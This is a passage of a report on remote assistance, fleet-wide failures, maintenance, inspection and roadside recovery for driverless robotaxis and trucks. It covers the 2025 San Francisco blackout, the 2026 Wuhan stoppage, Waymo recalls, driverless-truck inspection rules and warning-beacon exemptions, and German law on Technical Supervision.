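The assistant's work takes up 30 seconds of this, so the vehicle waits about 159 seconds for somebody to open its request. The team completes 70 requests every 30 seconds, or 2.33 a second, so about 370 vehicles are waiting at any moment (2.33 × 159). Assistants are helping another 70, and the remaining 560 are driving.

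| Time from an answer to the next request | Busy assistants | Average response time | Vehicles waiting for an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 8 | 30 seconds | Practically none |
| 10 minutes | 48 | About 30 seconds | Practically none |
| 4 minutes | 70 | 189 seconds | 370 |
| 2 minutes | 70 | 309 seconds | 650 |

Delays rise abruptly as requests become more frequent. Going from one request an hour to one every ten minutes makes the staff six times as busy but barely lengthens the wait for vehicles. A queue starts to build when the interval between requests falls below about 400 seconds, and after that each further request adds to the delay. Longer requests have a similar effect. If confusion at dark junctions meant an assistant needed 45 seconds instead of 30, the response time would rise from 189 to 403 seconds, and about 557 vehicles would be waiting.

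The calculation assumes that every assistant can answer every request, that all requests take equally long and that no vehicle gives up waiting. It also gives a long-run average for when the lights are out for hours. Waits may be longer at the start. If all 1,000 vehicles sent a request at the same instant, the last one would wait more than seven minutes for an answer.

Real queues can be shorter or longer than this. Waymo's cars often resolve a question while they wait, which shortens the queue if the software withdraws the request before an assistant opens it. But a car waiting in a traffic lane may block the car behind it, which then requests help too. Defective vehicles would make the queue much longer, since an assistant can seldom settle a fault in 30 seconds. Many of these cars would also need a crew on the street.

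### Causes that vehicles share

In a common-cause failure, one event affects many vehicles. The cause can be outside the company, such as a power cut, a flood or the loss of a mobile network. It can also be inside, because the company's vehicles run the same software, connect to the same servers and carry parts from the same batches. Careful maintenance of each vehicle doesn't remove the risk, since a server can fail while every vehicle is in perfect order.

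On 18 May 2022, Cruise lost contact with its whole fleet for about 20 minutes, and staff could not see where the cars were or talk to the people inside. On 28 June, nearly 60 of its cars stopped in San Francisco over about 90 minutes after losing touch with a company server, according to internal messages seen by Wired. Cruise's fleet was small, so employees could still clear the streets within hours.

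City officials saw the stoppages as a warning. Before California allowed robotaxis to operate commercially in San Francisco in August 2023, the city's transport and fire chiefs collected dozens of reports of cars that had come to a standstill, according to Fortune. They were especially worried about fire engines and ambulances.

### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers there. Traffic lights went dark along major roads, police officers directed traffic, and the city's emergency managers advised people to stay at home.

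Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. In its early days, the company also programmed them to ask a remote assistant for confirmation in some cases, which had worked in smaller outages. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the fire, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that their confirmation requests came in a "concentrated spike". A backlog built up, and some cars waited for answers on streets that were already full.

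Residents filmed the stopped cars. Fortune describes some at junctions with their hazard lights blinking, and others in the middle of junctions, where drivers had to swerve around them. One man counted five Waymo cars at the junction outside his flat, and his Uber driver had to weave between them to pick him up.

Waymo suspended the service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. It had the cars pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves to avoid adding to traffic. According to the company, most passengers on the road at the time completed their trips.

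SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later reported that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, many more than the first videos suggested. Fortune put the company's fleet in the city only in the hundreds, so the authority's figure may count some cars more than once. People had to retrieve a car by hand in at least 63 cases, and the city's first responders did so in at least two of them. At least three cars obstructed emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

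The power cut did not damage the cars' sensors, brakes or computers, and neither Waymo nor the city reported a wave of technical faults. The cars stopped because nobody answered their requests for help in time. The blackout is therefore direct evidence about help requests but only indirect evidence about what would happen if hundreds of cars reported faults. Still, a car with a real fault that evening would probably have needed help from some of the same people, and its passengers might have waited behind cars that only needed permission to cross a junction.

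In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, considered several explanations, which he labelled as speculation. The mobile networks might have failed along with the power, or the cars might have rejected all of the assistants' suggestions. He also suspected poor systems for sorting, queuing and assigning requests once they exceed the staff's capacity, a weakness he had seen elsewhere in the industry. Such systems can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would. He noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant would have had to free particular cars first, which is hard with software that treats each car separately.

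Waymo described a backlog of requests, which fits overload much better than a general failure of the mobile network. The backlog could have arisen because the company had too few people or because it used them badly. Waymo has not published the number of requests or the waiting times.

Koopman told Fortune that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. In his view, Waymo could not handle so many robotaxis at once and should have suspended service as soon as they started having trouble. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the road.

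The timing of the suspension seems to have been a management decision, and Waymo's explanation supports his point about capacity. But the software also contributed. A rule written for a small fleet required the cars to ask for confirmation, and nobody had changed it as the fleet grew. Waymo responded mainly with a software update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised better emergency procedures and more training for first responders.

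Smith is more critical of the cars' behaviour while they waited. A vehicle that keeps moving safely, or reaches a minimal risk condition, can count as Level 4. He argues that if it simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 may be the better description, because the system is relying on a person to resolve the problem. For four years he has wanted SAE International to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

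A committee of the city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on the blackout on 2 March 2026. Waymo apologised and explained that the surge in requests had slowed its answers to first responders as well as to its cars. In one case the city had waited almost an hour for a response. Officials said that removing stalled robotaxis was not the city's job and that firefighters and police officers should be free for emergencies. Waymo's representatives acknowledged this.

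The company told the supervisors that it had changed the ADS, given its hotline dispatchers more training and created a triage system to rank operational problems. It would not say how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, how many operators it had per vehicle, or when it would increase its capacity. The worldwide staffing figures were already public, but they don't show how many people Waymo can assign to one city in an emergency. Without that number, the supervisors could not judge whether the same thing would happen again.

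### The Wuhan stoppage of March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, a large number of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the road in Wuhan. No known power cut or other outside event explains it. Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that the police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m. and that traffic officers, transport officials and Apollo Go staff went out to the cars. In a video cited by Reuters in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a traffic officer said at least 100 vehicles were affected. Other accounts put the number as high as 200. Baidu had hundreds of cars in the city, so part of the fleet may have kept running.

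Several cars stopped on ring roads, which are elevated in places and have no traffic lights to slow the vehicles behind. The police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other drivers had rear-ended some of the robotaxis.

In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, passenger Lu Guanggu told Wang (2026) that his car had stopped on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road and that a trip of about 20 minutes had taken nearly two hours. The app still showed the trip as active, and his calls to customer service went unanswered. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car cited a "network issue". The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the traffic.

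HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓* adds that heavy lorries were passing him on both sides. Shortly after 10 p.m. the car drove itself to the edge of the road, but he still didn't dare get out because he didn't know where to walk. Police officers and an Apollo Go driver reached him after 11. If he remembered the times correctly, his car had stopped around 8 p.m., almost an hour before the first call to the police.

Other passengers had more luck. One of them, quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), read on his screen that the driving system had a problem and that staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, he pressed the SOS button. Someone answered within seconds, told him the network had failed and offered a refund, and he left the car. The two men's different experiences suggest that the company's phone lines were overloaded for at least part of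 the evening. A mass stoppage creates a queue of worried passengers as well as a queue of vehicles, and the two queues need different staff.

The police named a "system failure" as the preliminary cause and gave no details. On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said the city would publish the findings. Neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause by late July, according to *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. FintecDaily wrote in early September that Baidu had still not explained the cause.

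Messages to passengers mentioned a network problem, though a customer service agent on a busy night may have been repeating a standard phrase. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many cars were more likely to have stopped together because their connection to the company's servers broke down than because the driving software failed. That is plausible, but as far as is known he was not part of the investigation.

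The other explanation comes from an unnamed source. According to Carscoops, citing Nikkei Asia, Baidu's engineers commanded the cars to stop where they were and collect data. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* presents the same claim as a preliminary result of the official inquiry, with a final report expected by the end of May. No authority has publicly confirmed the claim.

The remedy depends on the cause. A broken connection would call for backup links and for cars that can leave the road without help. If engineers stopped the fleet by command, the connection was working, and Baidu would have needed better controls on who may send such an order. Lu's car eventually drove itself to the roadside, so at least that one could apparently still steer and brake.

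Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service the day after the stoppage. Four central government bodies then summoned eight companies and told them to inspect their own operations. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that by late April the authorities had also stopped issuing new permits. The pause prevented companies from adding robotaxis to their fleets, starting new trials or expanding to more cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*. Pony.ai and WeRide kept their existing services running. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) notes that this was at least the second pause in permits after an incident involving Baidu.

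The authorities completed an industry-wide review in late June and gradually resumed issuing permits. Apollo Go cars reappeared in Wuhan in July, some with safety drivers, and by August people in some outlying districts could book rides. A draft compulsory national standard, finished in June, would require an ADS to act sensibly with its own on-board equipment when the connection is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). Such a rule would help when a vehicle loses its connection but would do little when it receives a valid command to stop.

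### Remedies and what they cost

The cheapest way to shorten a queue is to have vehicles ask for help less often. In the example with 1,000 vehicles and 70 assistants, demand during the blackout would have to fall by about 37% before the staff could just keep up. Waymo's update for power cuts is meant to reduce demand in this way. Motional's experience suggests that requests about unusual stationary obstacles can become much rarer. They fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% by early 2026. The company didn't publish the total number of interactions, so requests overall may have fallen by less.

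Fewer requests also mean fewer human checks. Waymo introduced its confirmations as a precaution, and an assistant who looks at a dark junction may notice a police officer waving the car back. If the new software misjudges such a scene, every car with that version may make the same mistake. An operator could test for such mistakes by using recorded requests to compare what the car would have done alone with what the assistant advised.

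An operator could keep the human check by paying for extra staff. In the example, it would need at least 111 assistants during the blackout, and somewhat more to absorb chance variations, but only eight would have anything to do on a normal day. The operator could instead keep people on call, but they would need current training, and the queue would keep growing until they logged in. Waymo, for example, makes all its agents recertify every six months.

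Large operators can move staff between cities. Waymo's agents work from a shared pool, so people who normally answer requests from cars in Phoenix can help in San Francisco. But suppose the 70 assistants in the example also support 2,000 vehicles in other cities, each making one request an hour. Those vehicles take up about 17 assistants. If they keep their usual service, 53 assistants remain for the blackout, and the response time there rises from 189 to about 326 seconds. If a bad software release affected every city at once, no city would have staff to spare.

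Priority rules can't make the team faster, but they protect the people most at risk from a delay. If one request in twenty is urgent and goes straight to the front of the queue, it gets an assistant almost immediately, because one of the 70 assistants becomes free about every 0.4 seconds. The other vehicles wait only about eight seconds longer on average. This trade-off is well worth making if the software can identify which requests are urgent.

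A car often can't detect what makes its situation urgent. It may report that it is waiting at a dark traffic signal without detecting the ambulance three vehicles behind. The centre therefore has to combine the cars' messages with calls from the fire service, the police and passengers, and it needs staff to answer those calls. A fault report should also rank above a routine confirmation if the car can't safely stay where it is. But ranking the queue only by message type could place some cars too high and others too low. A working car in front of a fire station, for example, may be more urgent than a defective one in a car park.

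Once the queue is out of control, the operator can command the whole fleet to pull over and park. In the example, 70 assistants can keep up with requests from only 630 vehicles, so at least 370 would have to leave the road. At 6 metres per car, 370 cars need over 2 kilometres of free kerb, and the full fleet of 1,000 needs 6 kilometres. Cars already stuck at a junction may not be able to reach a kerb, and passengers have to find another way home on a night when many other people need one too.

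The command is therefore most useful early on, while the cars can still move, which is what Koopman meant when he said Waymo should have stopped sooner. But an operator that parks its fleet at the first sign of trouble will interrupt service for many small outages that the cars would have handled. It could reduce the disruption by halting new bookings first and letting cars finish their trips, and by applying the command only in districts without power.

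A fleet-wide command can also cause many vehicles to fail at once. A wrong click, an error in a script or a stolen password could stop every vehicle in a city, and the unconfirmed account of the Wuhan stoppage describes something very close to this. An operator can require two people to approve such an order and send it to a few cars before the rest. The wording also matters, because "park at the next safe place" leaves the ADS to choose the spot, while "stop now" may leave a passenger in the middle lane of a ring road. Every check delays the order in a real emergency, so the operator has to rehearse the procedure.

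Regulators can reduce waits for help by limiting fleet size. In the blackout example, each vehicle needs 30 seconds of an assistant's time in every 270, so one assistant can support nine vehicles. On an ordinary day, with one request per vehicle an hour, the same person could support about 120. A city that wanted prompt answers even in a blackout would have to limit a company with 70 assistants to about 630 vehicles, though the same staff could support about 8,400 in normal conditions. Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles and have since relaxed the rule. A fixed ratio is easy to inspect, but it gives a company little reason to improve its software, because the company needs the same number of staff however often its vehicles need help.

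A limit can also vary with the workload. Zoox told Senator Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are in real time. When necessary, it brings in more people, transfers work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. This approach avoids most of the drawbacks of a permanent cap, but it works less well when demand jumps within minutes, because the cars already on the road still need remote help or a place to park.

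None of these measures helps much if an earthquake takes out the mobile network and also blocks the roads for recovery crews. Smith and his fellow legal scholar Matt Wansley want developers, regulators and local officials to plan for that combination, including in a city that has come to depend on robotaxis to get people out.

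## Maintenance, inspection and roadside recovery

Most defects develop slowly enough for an operator to repair them in a depot before they stop a vehicle on the road. A driver may notice that a car has begun to pull slightly to one side. In a driverless fleet, software has to find such changes in the telemetry and the logs that vehicles upload after their trips. If it misses one, somebody has to find the defect during an inspection, or a crew may have to collect the vehicle from the roadside.

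### Slow changes within tolerance

Condition monitoring means tracking measurements over days or weeks while they are still within their limits. Predictive maintenance uses the trend to estimate when a part will reach its limit, so the operator can book a repair before then.

| Condition | Slow change that may indicate a defect | What can mislead the software |
|---|---|---|
| Tyre pressure | One tyre loses air faster than the others | Cold weather, which lowers the pressure in all of them |
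| Brake wear | The car needs more brake pressure for the same deceleration | A heavy load or a downhill road |
| Battery health | A full charge delivers less energy, or one cell's voltage moves away from the rest | Cold, which reduces capacity temporarily |
| Sensor alignment | The lidar and cameras disagree more and more about where an object is | Heat, which makes the mounts expand during the day |
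| Repeated minor faults | The same code appears and clears several times a week | New software with a stricter check |

Comparing a car's tyres with one another removes many misleading effects. The pressure in a tyre at 250 kilopascals drops by about 12 kilopascals when the air inside cools by 10 °C, so a fixed alarm limit would cause false alarms on the first cold night of autumn. If three tyres lose 12 kilopascals and the fourth loses 20, the fourth probably has a leak. Motional cites an NHTSA estimate that faulty equipment causes 44,000 crashes a year, 35% of them due to badly inflated or worn tyres.

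Brakes are harder to monitor on an electric robotaxi because the motors do most of the slowing. The pads wear slowly, but rarely used brakes can corrode, and they produce little data, so a technician still has to inspect them.

An operator can see a pattern in minor faults only if it keeps a record of fault codes that have cleared. A loose connector, for example, may interrupt a camera for half a second on Monday, Wednesday and Saturday, and each time the fault clears before anyone reads the report.

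### From a drifting lidar to a booked repair

Suppose the mount of a robotaxi's roof lidar has worked slightly loose. Every day, software compares where the lidar and the cameras place poles, kerbs and other fixed objects. With invented numbers, the lidar now points 0.12 degrees away from its correct direction, and the error has grown by 0.02 degrees a day for the past week. The limit is 0.30 degrees, which would shift an object 100 metres away by about half a metre. The time left is:

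Days to the limit = (limit − current error) / daily growth = (0.30 − 0.12) / 0.02 = 9

The estimate is uncertain because the daily measurements vary. If the true growth is between 0.015 and 0.03 degrees a day, the car has between 6 and 12 days left. The software also checks the rest of the fleet. If hundreds of lidars had moved in the same direction overnight, a software update or a change in the weather would be a more likely cause than hundreds of loose mounts.

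Only this car has changed, so the software schedules a garage visit in three days, when the car will be charging overnight anyway. Even if the error grows at the fastest rate, it will be 0.21 degrees by then. A technician tightens the mount, cleans the lidar and parks the car in front of targets at known positions. The software calculates a new correction, and the car returns to service after a final check. If the technician recalibrated the lidar without tightening the mount, the error would start growing again the next day, so the software has to keep tracking it after the repair.

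Booking the visit too early costs money. The car earns nothing in the garage, and a technician who disturbs a healthy part can leave a connector loose. In the camera repair that Cruise documented in October 2023, the work order stayed open for about seven hours. Waiting too long can leave the car with poor sensor data or stop it during a trip. An early visit pays for itself if:

Chance of failure before the next scheduled visit × extra cost of a failure on the road > extra cost of the early visit

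If an early visit costs an extra $200 and a failure on the road costs an extra $4,000, the operator should bring the car in once the chance of failure exceeds 5%. This rule counts only money, so it suits a cleaning pump better than a steering motor. For parts whose failure could injure someone, engineers need to set a limit that the maintenance planner can't relax to avoid losing fares. Operators publish little about where they set such limits, and outsiders can't tell whether they take vehicles out of service too late.

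### From a pattern across the fleet to a recall

A defect that looks like bad luck on one car can stand out across a fleet. Suppose a fleet of 3,000 cars averages six lidar faults a week, and 300 of the cars carry lidars from a new batch. If the batch were no worse than the rest, those 300 cars would average 0.6 faults a week and would have four or more in about one week in 300. Four faults in a week would therefore justify a closer look. But an operator that compares 100 such groups every week, by part, software version or depot, will see a result that unusual by chance about once every three weeks. Engineers should examine the lidars, or wait for more data if the risk is low, before they blame the batch.

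If the defect is real, the operator can keep its vehicles away from certain roads or weather, ground them, replace a part or update the software. A recall is a separate legal step, in which the manufacturer reports a safety defect and its remedy to NHTSA. If the remedy is a software update, the vehicles may already have it by then. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox resumed service in all its areas in April 2025 after confirming that its vehicles had the new software. Its safety committee decided on the recall afterwards.

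One pattern of driving errors can also have several causes. Zoox told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) that it had found more than one reason why its robotaxis were crossing lane lines unnecessarily near junctions. Fixing only the most common cause would have made the crossings rarer without ending them.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

The clearest example of operating data leading to a recall involved driving behaviour rather than broken parts. In September 2025, Waymo updated the software in much of its fleet, changing how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. On 22 September, one car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the event through field monitoring, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), and the police had not issued a citation for it.

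The rate of such events rose, and in October engineers traced the behaviour to the new software. A car waiting for a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the path. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee approved a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule. The company installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November. On 2 December, its Safety Board decided to recall the software on 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update.

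The installation was finished 56 days after the first known event. The filing lists no restriction on driving near school buses during that time, although it lists 12 police citations. No car hit anyone. Waymo could not have relied on fault reports to find the problem, because a car does not report a fault when its software treats clearing the road for a bus as correct. The company had to compare what its cars did with what the law required.

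In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, and most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Operators therefore have to keep counting the same kinds of events after a repair.

### Restrictions while engineers look for a remedy

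Waymo acted faster after an empty car drove into a flooded section of road on 20 April 2026. The car had detected the water but only slowed down. That day, the company used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. It decided on a recall four days later. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo was still developing the final remedy in May. A restriction works well when the operator can predict where and when the danger will arise.

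Freeway closures were harder to predict. On 11 April, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks, and on 19 April five cars did the same. The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how it learned of and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the works or prioritised avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

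Waymo restricted freeway driving again and in June decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. It began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. By 29 June, every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the update.

The problem came back in the autumn. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report based on Carscoops, counts eight times that Waymo robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo narrowed its operating limits on 6 November, but three more cars entered a coned-off area on 9 November. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's robotaxis from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety".

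Waymo stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States and filed a new recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles. It had no finished remedy and reported no collisions or injuries. Both earlier rounds of measures had followed known events in Phoenix and the Bay Area, and apparently neither covered all the other ways a road crew can close a lane. Grounding the whole fleet would have been excessive, since the cars could still use city streets. Waymo lost some trips by banning freeway driving completely, but the ban did not depend on the software recognising a closure.

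### Daily inspection without a driver

Some defects never appear in the data, so people still have to look at the vehicles. Every morning, Motional's staff carry out a 16-step visual inspection of each robotaxi due to go out and log the result of every step. They check the lamps, wipers, fluids and brakes and look for warning lights that have come on overnight. They also confirm that the car has the right software and is locating itself precisely. A car that returns to the garage at noon must pass again before it can leave and signal to Uber and Lyft that it is available. Motional set this routine itself, whereas German law sets inspection duties for driverless vehicles.

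US trucks fall under Part 396 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which gives much of the inspection work to the driver. Before setting off, the driver must make sure that the truck is in safe condition, read the last inspection report and sign it if it lists defects. After the day's work, the driver must report in writing any defect that could make the truck unsafe or cause a breakdown. The report must cover the brakes, steering, lights, tyres and trailer coupling, among other parts. The trucking company, or carrier, must repair any defect likely to affect safety before the truck goes out again. It must also maintain its trucks systematically and have each one fully inspected at least once every 12 months.

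The driver's written report serves much the same purpose as a remote fault report, but it can also include defects that no sensor measures, such as a cracked hose or a loose mudguard. A driverless truck has nobody to write this report, or to press the brake pedal or switch on the lamps when an officer inspects the truck at the roadside.

### The CVSA programme for driverless trucks

The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), an association of North American enforcement agencies and industry members, examined whether each step of its inspection procedure could be automated. CVSA (2023) compared eight options and concluded that current roadside inspections were incompatible with driverless trucks. It kept the existing system for Levels 1 to 3, but added a dashboard light to confirm that the automation is working. For Levels 4 and 5, it developed the Enhanced Commercial Motor Vehicle (CMV)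 Inspection Program.

Under the programme, CVSA trains the carrier's employees to inspect its trucks. The course lasts 40 hours, and candidates need 90% to pass, according to CVSA. CVSA (2025) counted 68 certified inspectors in June 2025. The inspectors check the tractor and trailer before departure, and the truck may leave only if they find no defects. FreightWaves' *Robot trucks get their own safety inspection treatment* reports that the inspection takes about 40 minutes, twice as long as for a truck with a driver.

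Inspectors check the truck again at set intervals during a long journey. A supporter of the programme quoted in FleetOwner's *CVSA approves new inspection regime for autonomous trucks* expected at least one inspection every 24 hours. The standard is slightly looser on the way, and a truck may continue to its destination with minor defects that are not critical to safety, according to *ADS-Equipped Trucks' Inspection Procedures*, a brief from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI).

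Inspectors could become a bottleneck as fleets grow. One person can complete at most 12 inspections of 40 minutes in an eight-hour shift. A fleet of 2,000 trucks, each inspected once a day, would need about 167 inspectors per day, before counting breaks or travel.

While moving, the truck must signal to roadside officers that it has passed its inspection, that its ADS as a whole is functioning and that it is within its operational design domain. It can then drive past fixed inspection sites. Officers stop it only after a crash or if they see an imminent hazard, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking. In Texas, officers can view the details of an electronic inspection on a web portal.

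Daily inspections are more regular than the random roadside checks they replace, and a truck with a small defect can't leave its terminal. But officers lose most of their chances to check the carrier's work independently. If a trailer lamp fails at nine in the morning, a message that the truck passed inspection at six won't show it. Heavy Duty Trucking describes a proposal to partly address this problem by adding data on brakes, lights and tyres to the electronic message. This would work only for parts that have sensors, and many trailers have few sensors.

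### Warning devices beside a stopped truck

If a truck breaks down on a highway, its driver must put out warning triangles or similar devices within 10 minutes. One goes about 10 feet (3 metres) from the truck on the traffic side, and two more go about 100 feet (30 metres) away, one in each direction. Near a bend or the crest of a hill, the driver must place a device up to 500 feet (150 metres) from the truck, so that approaching drivers see it before they see the truck.

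Aurora asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, to accept flashing lights on the cab instead. FMCSA (2024) denied a joint application from Aurora and Waymo, saying the exemption lacked the monitoring controls needed for highway safety, according to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light*. Land Line belongs to the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which opposes the change.

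Aurora sued, then dropped the case after it received a three-month waiver in October 2025. FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) suspended the rules on the type, number and placement of warning devices, and a rule that lamps must burn steadily. It allowed renewal if Aurora met the conditions.

In April 2026, FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) invited comments on a five-year exemption. Aurora supported its application with data from the first three months of the waiver, when 34 trucks drove over 500,000 miles and used their beacons for nearly 10 hours without a malfunction, according to Land Line's *Driverless trucks seek exemption to avoid regulatory roadblock*. That averages less than 18 minutes per truck, which is reasonable evidence that the beacons work but far too little to show whether more or fewer vehicles would hit the trucks.

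OOIDA's main objection concerns bends, hills and failures of the truck itself. In Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026), one commenter argues that triangles matter because they warn drivers in advance, not merely because they are visible. On a straight road, a triangle adds little because drivers can see a high beacon from much further away. Behind a bend, a triangle 500 feet from the truck may warn drivers while the beacon is still out of sight. At 75 mph (120 km/h), that distance gives them 4.5 seconds, compared with 0.9 seconds for a triangle at 100 feet. A triangle also works if the truck has lost all electrical power, which may be the reason it stopped.

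FMCSA acknowledged that beacons may fail in unusual cases, such as when a truck lies on its side. It replied that triangles can fall over, and that drivers may misplace them or be too badly hurt to set them out. It had no data suggesting that beacons fail more often than triangles. The reply is a fair answer to the claim that triangles are always reliable, but a lack of data can't show that the two are equally safe. The case for beacons is stronger on speed and people's safety, since nobody has to walk along a highway to switch them on.

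On 7 October 2026, the FMCSA granted an exemption that lets driverless trucks use flashing beacons instead of warning triangles until 7 October 2031. The beacons must be visible from the front and rear and start flashing within five minutes, while the ordinary hazard lights stay on. Carriers must report within five days any crash that occurs while a truck is required to use its beacons, and must report on their operations every year. Other companies with Level 4 trucks can use the exemption if they notify the agency, and Kodiak AI plans to do so, according to *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026).

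A court case over the earlier waivers was still open when the exemption took effect. Kostas Giannoulias, who hauls freight by van in Texas and Oklahoma, argued that the waivers put him at greater risk of hitting a stopped truck. On 5 October, a federal appeals court refused to suspend the waiver while it reviewed the case. That same day, he asked the court to reconsider, citing internal material from an Aurora employee. Aurora asked the court to seal that material.

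### Collecting a vehicle from the road

A beacon protects the truck only until somebody arrives. Staff first have to decide whether the vehicle needs a driver, a technician or a tow truck, and a wrong diagnosis can send the wrong crew. On site, the crew secures the scene, makes sure the ADS can't set the vehicle in motion and helps any passengers out. If the steering and brakes work, a crew member may be able to drive the vehicle away. Otherwise it needs a tow, often on a flatbed, because towing many electric cars with their driven wheels on the ground can damage the motors.

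Police officers and firefighters may want to move a vehicle before the crew arrives. They can drive a car with a steering wheel once the ADS has released the controls, which may require a call to the operator. A Zoox robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so they can't drive it. An override that depends on the operations centre may fail when many vehicles stop together, as they did in the San Francisco blackout, because an officer can't wait on the phone while a fire engine is stuck behind the car.

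Rudin and colleagues propose that companies measure their response time to stopped vehicles and count recoveries and disruptions to emergency services. Operators rarely publish such figures. One passenger in Wuhan waited three hours for help, but that was a single car on an unusually bad night.

Vehicles can also queue for field crews. Suppose ten crews have to collect 63 cars, the minimum number of manual retrievals during the blackout, and each retrieval takes 45 minutes including travel. The crews would need seven rounds, which would take five and a quarter hours, or longer if dark junctions slowed them down. For trucks, distance is the greater problem. On a 240-mile (390 km) highway route, roughly the distance from Dallas to Houston, a crew from the nearer end may have to drive 120 miles, which takes two hours at 60 mph. A loaded truck also needs a heavy tow vehicle, which may be even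 further away.

The operator pays its own crews and usually the towing company, but blocked roads delay other people, and the public pays for the time that police officers and firefighters spend on recoveries. SFCTA and its counterpart in neighbouring Contra Costa County are also using a federal grant to draw up better emergency procedures. Charging operators for each vehicle that public employees have to move would give them a direct reason to keep more crews nearby, but the charge would have to exceed the cost of a crew that spends most of its shifts waiting.

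## What the law requires and what operators disclose

Most of the practices described so far are the operators' own choices. Unless the law sets a rule, the company decides who reads a report about a weak lidar, how soon they read it and whether the car may finish its trip. The vehicle's report has to reach the operator within seconds to be useful. The company's reports to a public authority can take days or months, because officials use them to judge whether the whole service is safe. A law can set strict requirements for reports from the vehicle to the operator and still leave the authorities with little information, or the reverse.

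### Germany's Technical Supervision

Germany regulates fault reports to the operator in unusual detail. Since July 2021, sections 1d to 1l of its Road Traffic Act have allowed driverless vehicles to operate in areas that the authorities have approved. Every such vehicle needs a "Technical Supervision", meaning a natural person who can switch off the vehicle remotely and approve its manoeuvres.

Under section 1e, the vehicle must be able to report any impairment of its functions to this person immediately. It must also send signals about its own condition and give enough warning when it needs a decision. If a technical failure affects its driving, or if it loses its radio link, it has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. A robotaxi with a weak roof lidar would therefore have to report the problem once the loss of range counted as an impairment. The Act doesn't define that point, so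 it depends largely on the manufacturer's checks and on the authority that approves the vehicle.

Section 1f requires the person acting as Technical Supervision to evaluate the signals about the vehicle's condition, take any measures that road safety requires, and contact the passengers immediately after the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition. The person must switch the vehicle off as soon as it signals the need. When the vehicle proposes a way to continue, the person may approve it only if the data are good enough to judge it and the manoeuvre is safe. Nobody has to watch the vehicle constantly. In German law, "immediately" means without culpable delay, and the Act sets no limit in seconds.

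The Act's rule on lost links is closer to Motional's practice of stopping the car than to Zoox's description of a robotaxi that can keep driving without a connection. But like the companies' answers, the Act doesn't specify how long an interruption must last before it counts as a lost link.

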